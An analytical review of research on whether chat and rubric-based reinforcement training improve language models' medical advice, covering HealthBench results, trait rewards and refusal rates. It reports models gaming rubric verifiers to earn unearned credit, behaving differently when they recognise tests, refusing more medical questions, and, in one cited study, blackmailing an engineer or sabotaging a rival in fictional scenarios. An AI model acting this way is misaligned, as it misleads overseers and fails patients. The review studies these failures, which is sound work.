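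Outside medicine, three of the four policies also did worse than the original model on BiGGen-Bench's safety tasks. The original scored 61.7, the policies trained with the two single evaluators scored 56.7 and 61.1, and the one trained with the method from *Chasing the Tail* scored 55.7. Only the policy trained with the five roles improved, to 66.7. This may be partly because the educator's instructions list misconceptions among the things to avoid, and Fu and colleagues describe safety as one of that role's concerns.

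*RubricArmor* (October 2026) provides a third test. It improves rubrics through rounds of adversarial revision and tests the resulting policies on HealthBench-Hard with the same three Qwen models. Its method had the highest average on all three and the best score in nine of the 15 combinations of model and axis. Communication quality was again a strong point, with the best score on every model. The paper argues that the gains are unlikely to come from exploiting the training rubrics, because the physicians' criteria played no part in training. This is a fair argument against tricks that work only on one particular rubric, but it does not rule out habits that raise scores on almost any rubric, such as listing more possibilities.

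### Small models, measured once

All three papers used only small models from the Qwen family. The largest has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants most patients use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets zero on HealthBench-Hard under the official scoring. A model that weak can gain a good deal by covering obvious points. A stronger model already covers them, so it may gain less or improve in other ways. Qwen3-4B, which had the highest starting score, did gain the least under the two-trial method, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

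The original policies had also been through chat training before these experiments began. "Instruct" in a model's name means that its developer has already tuned it to follow users' requests. The experiments therefore measure the effect of further chat training, not how the first round changed the model's medical answers, an effect that could have been much larger or even opposite.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues give error bars for their health results, which matters because most of the differences are between one and three points. Both papers measured the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and their averages for it were close, at 25.1 and 25.6, but their axis scores differed more. Communication quality was 46.1 in one paper and 40.6 in the other, and completeness was 10.4 and 14.9. The 5.5-point gap in communication quality is larger than any gain Yang and colleagues report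 on any axis. Differences in set-up probably cause much of the gap, and those would affect a model equally before and after training. Even so, the gap is a reason not to read much into a change of a point or two on a single axis.

The 14 improvements out of 15 are also weaker evidence than they sound, because the five policies trained from the same model are all compared with a single measurement of that model. If that measurement was too low by chance, all five would appear to have improved.

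Selective publication may also hide losses. All three teams had a new reward to recommend and used the health test to support it. A team whose reward failed on medicine could have left the test out. No comparable group has set out to find harm from everyday chat training either, so the absence of a large reported loss is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

The most serious gap in the evidence on reliability is that neither Yang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues count dangerous replies or report the worst of several attempts. Their averages don't show whether the trained models miss emergencies more often.

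### How much medicine do the chat prompts contain?

HealthBench-Hard is an out-of-domain test for these policies only if their training had little to do with health. But some everyday requests are medical, and neither paper mentions removing them. The number of medical requests among the 2,000 or so prompts depends on what counts as a health question.

The strictest count, from Paruchuri and colleagues, implies about ten health conversations in a sample of 2,000. An earlier stage of their filtering removed everything that was not about health, along with academic questions, fiction and sexual material. It left about 37,000 conversations, or 1.8% of the two collections they searched, which would mean about 36 in a sample of 2,000.

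A broader definition of "medical" gives a much higher share. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026) gathered 103,575 queries from collections of general chat. Most of the sources come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models, and some of the queries come from WildChat. A language model classed 7,034 of the 103,575 queries, or 6.8%, as medical. The categories include exam questions, medical translation and insurance paperwork as well as symptoms and treatment. At that rate, 2,000 prompts would contain about 136 medical ones. The share in WildChat may well be lower, since Chatbot Arena has different users and one of the sources was a set of expert questions.

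So the training sets probably contained between ten and 140 prompts with some medical content, most of which would not have resembled a consultation. Of the conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected, 55% had only one user message, and requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of message. The most common subjects were general health, mental health and diet. One of their examples is "What is a vasectomy?" A rubric for such a question rewards a clear explanation, so it teaches the policy little about taking a history or spotting an emergency.

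Mental health prompts were a partial exception, because users often described their main problem first. A few dozen such prompts could plausibly teach a model something about clinical conversations.

Removing the health prompts and training again would settle the matter. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) includes a similar test. It reports that a model trained with 5% of its data designed to teach beneficial traits did better on health tests than a compute-matched baseline trained without those data. Some of the prompts concerned health and science, so the researchers trained another model without them, and the improvement on health remained. This is good evidence that training on other subjects can improve medical answers. But those data were chosen to instil particular traits, unlike WildChat prompts, so the result doesn't show what would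 happen if a model were trained on WildChat without its health prompts.

### Training on medical prompts instead

Comparing these gains with those from medical prompts helps show how large they are. Three teams have trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a close relative of one of the models above, mostly or entirely on medical questions. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Linus and colleagues, 2025) used simulated consultations between doctors and patients. Lyu and colleagues used the 7,034 medical queries from their search. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of 90% medical prompts and 10% chat and instruction-following prompts.

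| Study | Training prompts | HealthBench-Hard before | After | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (Qwen3-4B) | about 2,000 from WildChat | 35.7 | 37.7 | mean of axes, clipped early |
| Fu and colleagues (Qwen2.5-3B) | 2,000 from WildChat | 25.6 | 32.1 | mean of axes |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,082 medical | 7.0 | 27.5 | official |
| Lyu and colleagues | 7,034 medical | 5.2 | 22.9 | official |
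| Zhu and colleagues | 5,166, of which 90% medical | 6.3 | 39.0 | official |

Medical training raised the score by 18 to 33 points, and chat training raised it by two to seven. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the first two rows were scored differently. For example, before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0 in the official results of Wang and colleagues and 29.0 in those of Yang and colleagues.

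Wang and colleagues also publish scores for each of the five axes, and the plain mean of these makes their result more comparable with the others. By that measure, their model rises from 25.5 to 35.1 with about 2,000 medical dialogues, a gain of 9.6 points instead of more than 20. This is still several times what Yang and colleagues got from a similar number of WildChat prompts, and about one and a half times Fu and colleagues' best result.

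Medical subject matter is only one of several reasons for their larger gain. They wrote their rubrics with the help of examples from HealthBench itself. Although they excluded the hard conversations and filtered out near-copies, they still trained their policy on criteria in the style of the test. They also trained for longer, with 320 update steps in one of their basic configurations.

More dialogues raised the official score further, to 33.6 with about 8,000 and 37.3 with 28,000, but each additional dialogue helped less. The first 2,000 had added roughly one point per hundred. If medical prompts in a WildChat sample worked at the same rate, 36 of them would add about 0.4 points and 136 about 1.3, though the first few may well help more than the average one. The scores and training schedules differ too much for a proper estimate, but these figures are large enough that stray health questions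 could account for part of a two-point gain from "general" chat. The result of Lyu and colleagues also supports this, because training on only the medical part of ordinary chat collections (7,034 queries) raised the score by almost 18 points.

The two kinds of training also improve different things. Training on Wang and colleagues' smallest set raised completeness from 0.8 to 38.1 and accuracy from 24.1 to 31.8, but lowered communication quality from 57.5 to 45.3. In the best chat-trained policies, communication quality rose and accuracy changed little. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown by theme, the score for conversations about emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 39.9, and the score for those in which the model should seek missing context rose from 8.5 to 37.8. The man with the tight chest depends on both abilities. The WildChat studies report no scores by theme, so they don't show whether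 chat training made a policy more or less likely to send him to hospital.

Medical training also made the policy of Zhu and colleagues worse at some tasks. Its score fell from 87.3 to 74.7 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and from 76.4 to 71.8 on PubMedQA, which tests how well it answers questions about biomedical research papers. Both declines come from a single training run. Zhu and colleagues repeated the HealthBench-Hard evaluation three times on the same trained policy and got scores between 37.9 and 40.0. That two-point range is small next to a gain of 33 points, but it is as large as many of the gains from WildChat.

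Transfer in the opposite direction, from medical training to general chat, appears to be strong. After Lyu and colleagues trained their model only on medical queries, its score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, a test of general chat, rose from 15.0 to 39.7, and its score on creative writing rose from 13.2 to 55.3. Like AlpacaEval scores, these can exaggerate modest improvements. The most likely explanation is that rubric training on any subject teaches some general habits, such as keeping track of what the user asked for and organising the advice. Those habits would also explain why chat training helps a little on health.

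General habits don't include clinical judgement, and users' preferences are a poor substitute for it. Lyu and colleagues collected medical queries, each with two replies and a record of which one an ordinary user had preferred. Three physicians then judged each pair. Individual physicians agreed with the users in only 60% to 64% of cases, when guessing would give about 50%, and all three physicians chose the same reply in just 55% of the pairs. A reward model trained on the users' choices therefore starts out as a weak measure of what clinicians value, even when the prompts are medical.

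The subject of the prompts also explains only part of the gain from medical training. Zhu and colleagues trained on the same 5,166 prompts with several rewards, and changing the reward raised the score by up to 15 points. The score was between 23.6 and 26.0, depending on the model, when a single model wrote the criteria and the verifier answered yes or no, which is close to what the WildChat studies did. It rose to 32.7 when they kept only criteria that three models had proposed independently, to 36.4 when they also deducted credit for wrong statements instead of treating them like omissions, and to 39.0 when they added a way of breaking ties between equally scored replies.

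## Does it matter what the reward asks for?

Zhu and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the prompts fixed, and health scores changed a great deal, but nine in ten of those prompts were medical. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which eight OpenAI researchers published in June 2026, compares rewards on conversations about many subjects and then tests the models on health. It also has controls that the WildChat studies lack.

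### Replacing 5% of the training data

The researchers began with a list of 15 traits they wanted a model to show. Truthfulness, as they define it, means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports. Downside-aware planning means spotting hazards early and matching caution to the stakes. Situational attunement means reading the user's real state and giving help they can use right now. The researchers combined these traits with 12 subject areas, including health, law, music and mathematics, and had a language model write conversations to test a particular trait in a particular area. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. They steered that model towards situations where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough.

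In one engineering conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This would require changing the firmware while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that works, a tiny test group if an update is unavoidable, clear conditions for stopping, and a plain statement of the remaining risk. A physician writing a rubric about coming off a medication might include much the same criteria.

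One model was then trained on a mixture of 95% standard data and 5% trait conversations. To separate the effect of the trait conversations from the effect of more training, a baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406, so training with the reward had strengthened the intended traits. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

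### What happened to the health scores

The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on nine of the ten evaluations concerning health or mental health. Seven of those gains were significant, and the model was not significantly worse on the tenth. It scored 0.479 against the baseline's 0.385 on one test of mental health support and 0.519 against 0.463 on another. On a test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance, it scored a perfect 1.000, while the baseline scored 0.825.

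The gains were largest on measures of factual accuracy, avoiding errors and clinically appropriate guidance, whereas the best policies in the WildChat results improved mainly in completeness and communication. In one of the study's examples, a user is stopping a benzodiazepine (a sedative) this week, will be home alone, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calm films. The baseline recommended five films and told the user to be gentle with themselves. The trait-trained model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about tapering, and suggested films for someone already on a supervised plan. A reward for following instructions could well score the baseline's reply higher, because it did exactly what the user asked. The researchers chose and shortened this example, so it isn't evidence of how often the warning would appear.

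Averaged over five health and mental health tests, the baseline scored 0.395 and the trait-trained model scored 0.455. When the researchers told the baseline to act as a cautious, helpful medical adviser, its average rose to 0.483, a larger gain than training gave without the prompt. The trait-trained model reached about 0.548 with the same prompt. Training made a bigger difference when the prompt asked for careless and overconfident medical guidance. The baseline fell to 0.144, while the trait-trained model fell only to about 0.336. This may be the more useful result for reliability, because users and app developers can give a model unhelpful instructions.

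The improvement did not depend on the health and science conversations in the 5%. The model trained without them made similar gains on HealthBench, medical question answering and two mental health tests.

The other 95% of the training data probably included health data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes it only as a standard mixture, but the accompanying blog post says that OpenAI puts health data into its models across training stages, so the starting model had probably seen plenty too. This can't explain why the baseline did worse, because the baseline trained on the standard mixture alone and would have received about 5% more of any health data in it. But the experiment doesn't show that trait training can improve the medical answers of a model with no medical training. A model that habitually looks for hazards can help the user with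 the benzodiazepine only if it already knows what sudden withdrawal can do.

### The same conversations with a different reward

Unlike standard data, the trait conversations describe difficult situations and are paired with a reward for particular conduct in them. To test whether practice on difficult situations is enough by itself, the researchers trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but replaced the trait reward with one for general helpfulness and following instructions.

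They report the result in q-values, which need some explanation. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. With the usual threshold of 0.05, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will look significant by chance, so 53 comparisons would yield two or three false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The q-value is the smallest number this produces at that rank or any later one. Here is an invented example with five tests:

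| Test | p-value | Rank | p × 5 / rank | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.010 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.036 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| D | 0.045 | 4 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| E | 0.600 | 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but only A and B have q-values below 0.05. Counting C and D as discoveries too would mean accepting that up to 5.6% of the discoveries are expected to be false.

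The researchers compared the models on ten evaluations, five of them on health or mental health. With the helpfulness reward, the model showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of the ten (every q-value was at least 0.75). If the correction covered these ten tests together, every p-value was at least 0.075, so none of the gains would have been significant even without the correction. With the trait reward, the model improved significantly on seven of the ten. (The seven out of ten in the previous section refers to a different set of tests.) The conversations were the same in both cases, so their content alone can't account for the improvement.

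This is the best evidence so far that the reward matters, though it shows less about helpfulness than it seems to. Standard training presumably already rewards helpfulness. If so, the control replaced a small part of the usual training with roughly more of the same, and we would expect a result close to zero. The researchers also compared each model with the baseline, but the most direct test of the two rewards would compare the models trained on them with each other.

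Chance during training could also have affected the results. The study's error bars show variation between test samples, but not how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same model again. The trait-trained model also beat the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering (0.305 against 0.234), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.762 against 0.715). The researchers cite these scores as evidence that trait training doesn't reduce ability. But training in truthfulness and fairness has no obvious connection with fixing software, so the scores could also mean that this training run went better overall. The other runs make this less likely, because luck would have had to favour the trait reward three times. Both models trained on a restricted set of trait conversations (one without health and science, the other with health alone)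 also beat the baseline, while the model trained with the helpfulness reward ended up level with it.

### Does the model just refuse more?

A cautious model can do well on safety tests by declining to answer. The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. The researchers therefore rescored 20 evaluations using only the cases that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of them, with an average gain of 0.110, and 14 of the gains were significant.

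So refusals don't explain the improvement as a whole, but the results for health are less even:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Score where both answered, baseline | Score where both answered, trait-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (internal version) | 4.7% | 8.4% | 0.375 | 0.394 |
| Medical question answering | 0.7% | 8.5% | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Mental health | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
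| Mental health, disallowed behaviour | 2.4% | 3.3% | 0.388 | 0.478 |
| Emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | 0.874 | 1.000 |

On HealthBench the gain shrinks to about 0.02, and refusals of medical questions rose twelvefold. Whether the refusals are a fault depends on what they contained. Refusing to diagnose the man with the tight chest serves him well if the model also tells him to call an ambulance, but fails him if it only declines, and the refusal rates don't distinguish between the two. Dropping the refused cases may also remove the prompts that the trait-trained model found hardest, so the remaining scores don't show how well it would have answered them.

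Caution could also make a model ask users unnecessary questions. The study tested for this, and on the cases that both models answered, the trait-trained model's score improved from 0.260 to 0.352. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model asks the questions a case needs, such as what is in the ear drops.

### Does it behave better only when it recognises a test?

Current models often detect when they are being tested. If trait training made the model better at detecting tests, its behaviour might improve in tests but not with patients. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 of their 53 evaluations that draw on real user conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them.

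The average gain on these 16 evaluations was 3.6 points. For the overall average to be 9.1, the average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points, roughly three times as much. Models recognising that they are being tested could explain part of this gap. Real conversations may also give a model fewer chances to misbehave than cases written to provoke it, which leaves less room for improvement. The 3.6-point gain is probably a better guide than 9.1 to what users would notice, although the 16 evaluations cover things such as deception and hacking as well as benefits to users.

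Models can sometimes recognize a test even when it uses real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, explains that for tasks involving tools, a second model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal the test. A medical conversation without tools should have fewer such clues. The post also describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, which gives some support for using such tests to compare models.

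### How different are the tests from the training?

The trait training that left out health and science data did not cover the subjects of the health tests, but both may reward the same conduct. HealthBench criteria reward a model for referring emergencies, admitting uncertainty and fitting the advice to the person. The traits of downside-aware planning, truthfulness and situational attunement describe nearly the same behavior. Four of the study's eight authors also helped build HealthBench, so their idea of a good medical answer may well have influenced which traits they chose.

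The researchers accept that training and tests may share such hidden features, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. If a few general tendencies lie behind many kinds of good behaviour, training them in one setting should improve behaviour in others. They looked for such tendencies in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, whereas chance alone would usually give a value between −0.019 and 0.029. It fell to 0.063 after they removed the influence of general ability. The evaluations therefore have some structure in common, but it is weak, and a model's score on one is usually a poor guide to its score on another.

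The overlap helps explain the result but also limits how broadly it applies. Rewarding a model for clinically useful conduct on other subjects can improve that conduct in medicine. A reward for persuasive cover letters or lively short stories encourages very little of that conduct, and the study gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

### Why did chat rubrics help when general helpfulness did not?

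Policies trained on WildChat with chat rubrics mostly gained a few points on health, but OpenAI's helpfulness reward brought no detectable gain. These findings are compatible because the WildChat studies compare a trained policy with the model it started from, while OpenAI compares two models after equally long training.

Suppose a model scores 0.30 on health before training. It scores 0.36 after standard training, 0.36 with 5% of extra helpfulness training, and 0.42 with 5% of trait training. A before-and-after study would correctly find that standard training raised the score by 0.06. A compute-matched comparison with standard training would also be correct in finding no gain from the extra helpfulness training and a gain of 0.06 from the trait training.

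The same arithmetic shows a limit of the OpenAI result. If the original model had scored 0.45, all three kinds of training would have made it worse at health, and the compute-matched comparison would look the same. The trait model's advantage over the baseline therefore doesn't show that its medical answers were better than the original model's. Developers need the compute-matched comparison to choose between rewards and a before-and-after comparison to decide whether to train at all.

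In one part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. HealthBench scores fell by 0.31 for the trait-trained model and by 0.35 for the other, which had not been through any reward-driven fine-tuning. The difference is hard to interpret without a matched baseline. It might come from the trait reward or from reward-driven training of any kind, and the researchers say they can't tell which.

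The studies also differ in other ways. The WildChat policies trained only on chat, so their reward applied throughout training, while OpenAI's helpfulness reward applied to only one-twentieth of it. The WildChat rubrics also listed criteria for each prompt. Within the WildChat studies, policies trained on the same prompts with different rewards finished one to six points apart on health, so the choice of reward made some difference there too, even though every reward was meant to describe a good chat reply.

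### Does alignment training usually carry over?

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is more mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the models, acting on their own in fictional scenarios, blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's work to reach a goal. The researchers attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat. That training was sufficient while people mainly used the models for chat, but the good conduct it taught did not carry over when the models began to act through software tools, a setting quite unlike a medical consultation.

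Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in which it resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with a reward model trained on preferences worked even less well, probably because the reward model judged proper conduct poorly in such situations. Training on examples in which the model also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, this training helped less than training on data very different from the test.

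The researchers used a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on this set matched the result of the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The result depended on the quality of the replies. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Training on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, and the benefit lasted through later reward-driven training.

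Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples rather than to maximize a reward, and none tested medical advice. Their results still support the OpenAI study's conclusion that the behavior a model learns in training can matter more than how closely the training topic resembles the test. They also suggest that if a model is tuned on cases that look like HealthBench, a better score on familiar cases may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

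Kutasov and colleagues also stress variety. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more complex background instructions to their chat prompts made the training carry over slightly better. In the OpenAI study, however, training only on trait conversations about health improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and significantly worsened one. The model cheated less on impossible programming tasks and was less deceptive in its written reasoning.

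Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account of Anthropic's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post describes a research team's plans, not an experiment, so it can't show how often such training fails or whether it fails in medicine. But it draws on work with far more recent models than those in *Teaching Claude Why*. OpenAI's positive result comes from one company's training mixture, and its researchers ask for tests on more varied families of models. A developer who adopts a trait reward would still have to check the medical answers directly, including how often the model refuses people who need urgent help.

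## Can the clinical score rise while the advice gets worse?

Developers usually check medical answers with a rubric, but the score can rise without any benefit to the patient. The verifier that grades the reply may give credit for something the reply doesn't contain. Or it may grade every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scale AI, measured both problems in models trained on medical and science prompts. It shows how scores can diverge from the quality of advice, but it doesn't test whether training on general chat has this effect.

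The researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (also used in the WildChat experiments), on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with gpt-oss-120b, which costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same replies. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of medical criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 83%.

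### Credit for what the reply doesn't contain

An error rate measured before training can be misleading, because training makes replies that earn credit by mistake more common. The researchers therefore tracked an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

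Suppose the policy now tells the man with the tight chest that the cause could be heartburn, a strained muscle or his heart, that sweating would be worrying, and that he should seek care if it gets worse. An invented rubric might produce these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Panel models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
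| Asks whether he is sweating or breathless | 6 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Explains what can cause a tight chest | 5 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why waiting until Monday is dangerous | 4 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria weigh 21 in total, and the panel unanimously rejects one that weighs 10, so the exploitation rate is 10/21, or 48%. The credit for explaining the danger of waiting is also wrong, but it isn't new, so it doesn't count. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 76%. The measure therefore tends to understate how often the panel disagrees.

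With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate on medical prompts rose from 39% to 65% during training. By the end, the panel judged that about two-thirds of what the policy was newly getting credit for was missing from its responses. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. In repeat runs with GPT-4o-mini and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

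The damage also showed on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, although the scores in its table give about a fifth. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. But the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no reason to stop.

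The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them, as when a reply mentions an ambulance but not that the man shouldn't drive himself. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the reply only implied or failed to explain. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point or just the right topic. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b cut the number of mistakes to about a seventh but hardly changed the proportions of each type.

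In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a particular criterion and asked GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required, while leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of this credit may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, but it would have to have done so very often to explain such high rates.

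In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this differs by region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gives it credit for asking. An error like this is especially harmful in medicine because it rewards the policy for a question it never asked.

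Some verifier errors do less harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concludes that the number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Flipping the rewards for a random 40% of the questions creates errors that the policy can't learn to trigger, and in one mathematics study this lowered the final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", and the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A policy can learn to write "python", just as it can learn to remark that guidelines differ between regions.

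### What the rubric leaves out

Even a flawless verifier would check only what the rubric lists. To separate this problem from verifier error, the Scale AI researchers had the panel of three models compare replies from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the original policy's replies on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

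Judging without the rubrics, the panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward what a reply includes. Presence-based criteria, which give credit for including something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics. Absence-based criteria, which give credit for avoiding something such as false statements or invented eligibility rules, made up 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but can't foresee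 every way an answer might be wrong, confusing or irrelevant.

Training raised the share of presence-based criteria the policy satisfied, which accounted for most of the rubric points, from 27.6% to 42.5%. Its result on absence-based criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Despite the additional warnings, the panel rated the replies slightly less safe than before training.

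HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The effect on HealthBench prompts was also weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42, while the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 over the same training, but the panel without rubrics preferred the original policy on 57% of the 718 prompts where both kinds of comparison produced a winner.

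*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger decline after training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and scoring it on HealthBench in two ways. Its coverage, the score on criteria written for each case, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about getting the decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the training three times with different random seeds. In answer to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

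The size of that fall depends heavily on the grader. The score fell 28 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only eight when graded by a model from the same family as the training verifier. Two models that compared the replies without any rubric also preferred the original policy, in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs on which they reached a stable decision.

### More words, more claims, more mistakes

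The Scale AI policy's replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers compared replies to the same prompt at different stages of training to see what else changed as the replies got longer. Comparing across prompts would have hidden the pattern, because hard prompts tend to produce low rubric scores and many mistakes.

Replies that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false didn't change with the presence-based score (−0.01), so the policy apparently made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

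This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. Under the panel's instructions, a reply with one or two errors earned a 5 for correctness, and a reply with three or four earned a 3. If a tenth of a model's claims are false, lengthening its replies from ten claims to 30 raises the number of errors from one to three and lowers the rating from 5 to 3, even though the model is as accurate per claim as before. The instructions also ranked a long list with several mistakes below a short, fully accurate reply.

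So the panel had no case-specific rubric, but it did apply a standard that penalized long replies. That is defensible in medicine, since one false statement can hurt a patient even if the rest of the reply is true. But the fall of 0.85 doesn't show that the policy lost medical knowledge.

It would be natural to blame length for all of this, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested that by changing one thing at a time. Each row below shows Qwen3-4B after medical training with a different version of the reward, apart from the first, which shows the original policy:

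| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Criteria scored one by one and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

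Shortening the replies by 42% barely helped. Keeping the criteria's wording the same, but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving the whole checklist a single overall score recovered slightly more. Adding up the criteria one by one therefore causes a good part of the loss. This is stronger evidence than the Scale AI correlations because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. But most of the loss remained under every version in the table, so adding up the criteria can't be the only cause.

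A test on the original policy's replies shows why adding up scores is risky. The researchers edited replies to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from harmless rephrasing. A reply to the man with the tight chest could therefore score higher if it dropped the advice to call an ambulance and mentioned a blood test for heart damage.

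### How far can the judges be trusted?

Most of this evidence rests on language models judging other language models. The Scale AI researchers compared their panel with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. The panel's unanimous verdict had a macro F1 of 80.5, only slightly higher than the 80.2 of the strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, and about four points above the 76.3 of the weak one, GPT-4o-mini. The replies in that check came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either verifier, so the gap could well be wider for models that had. Physicians did not compare the trained policy's replies with the original's.

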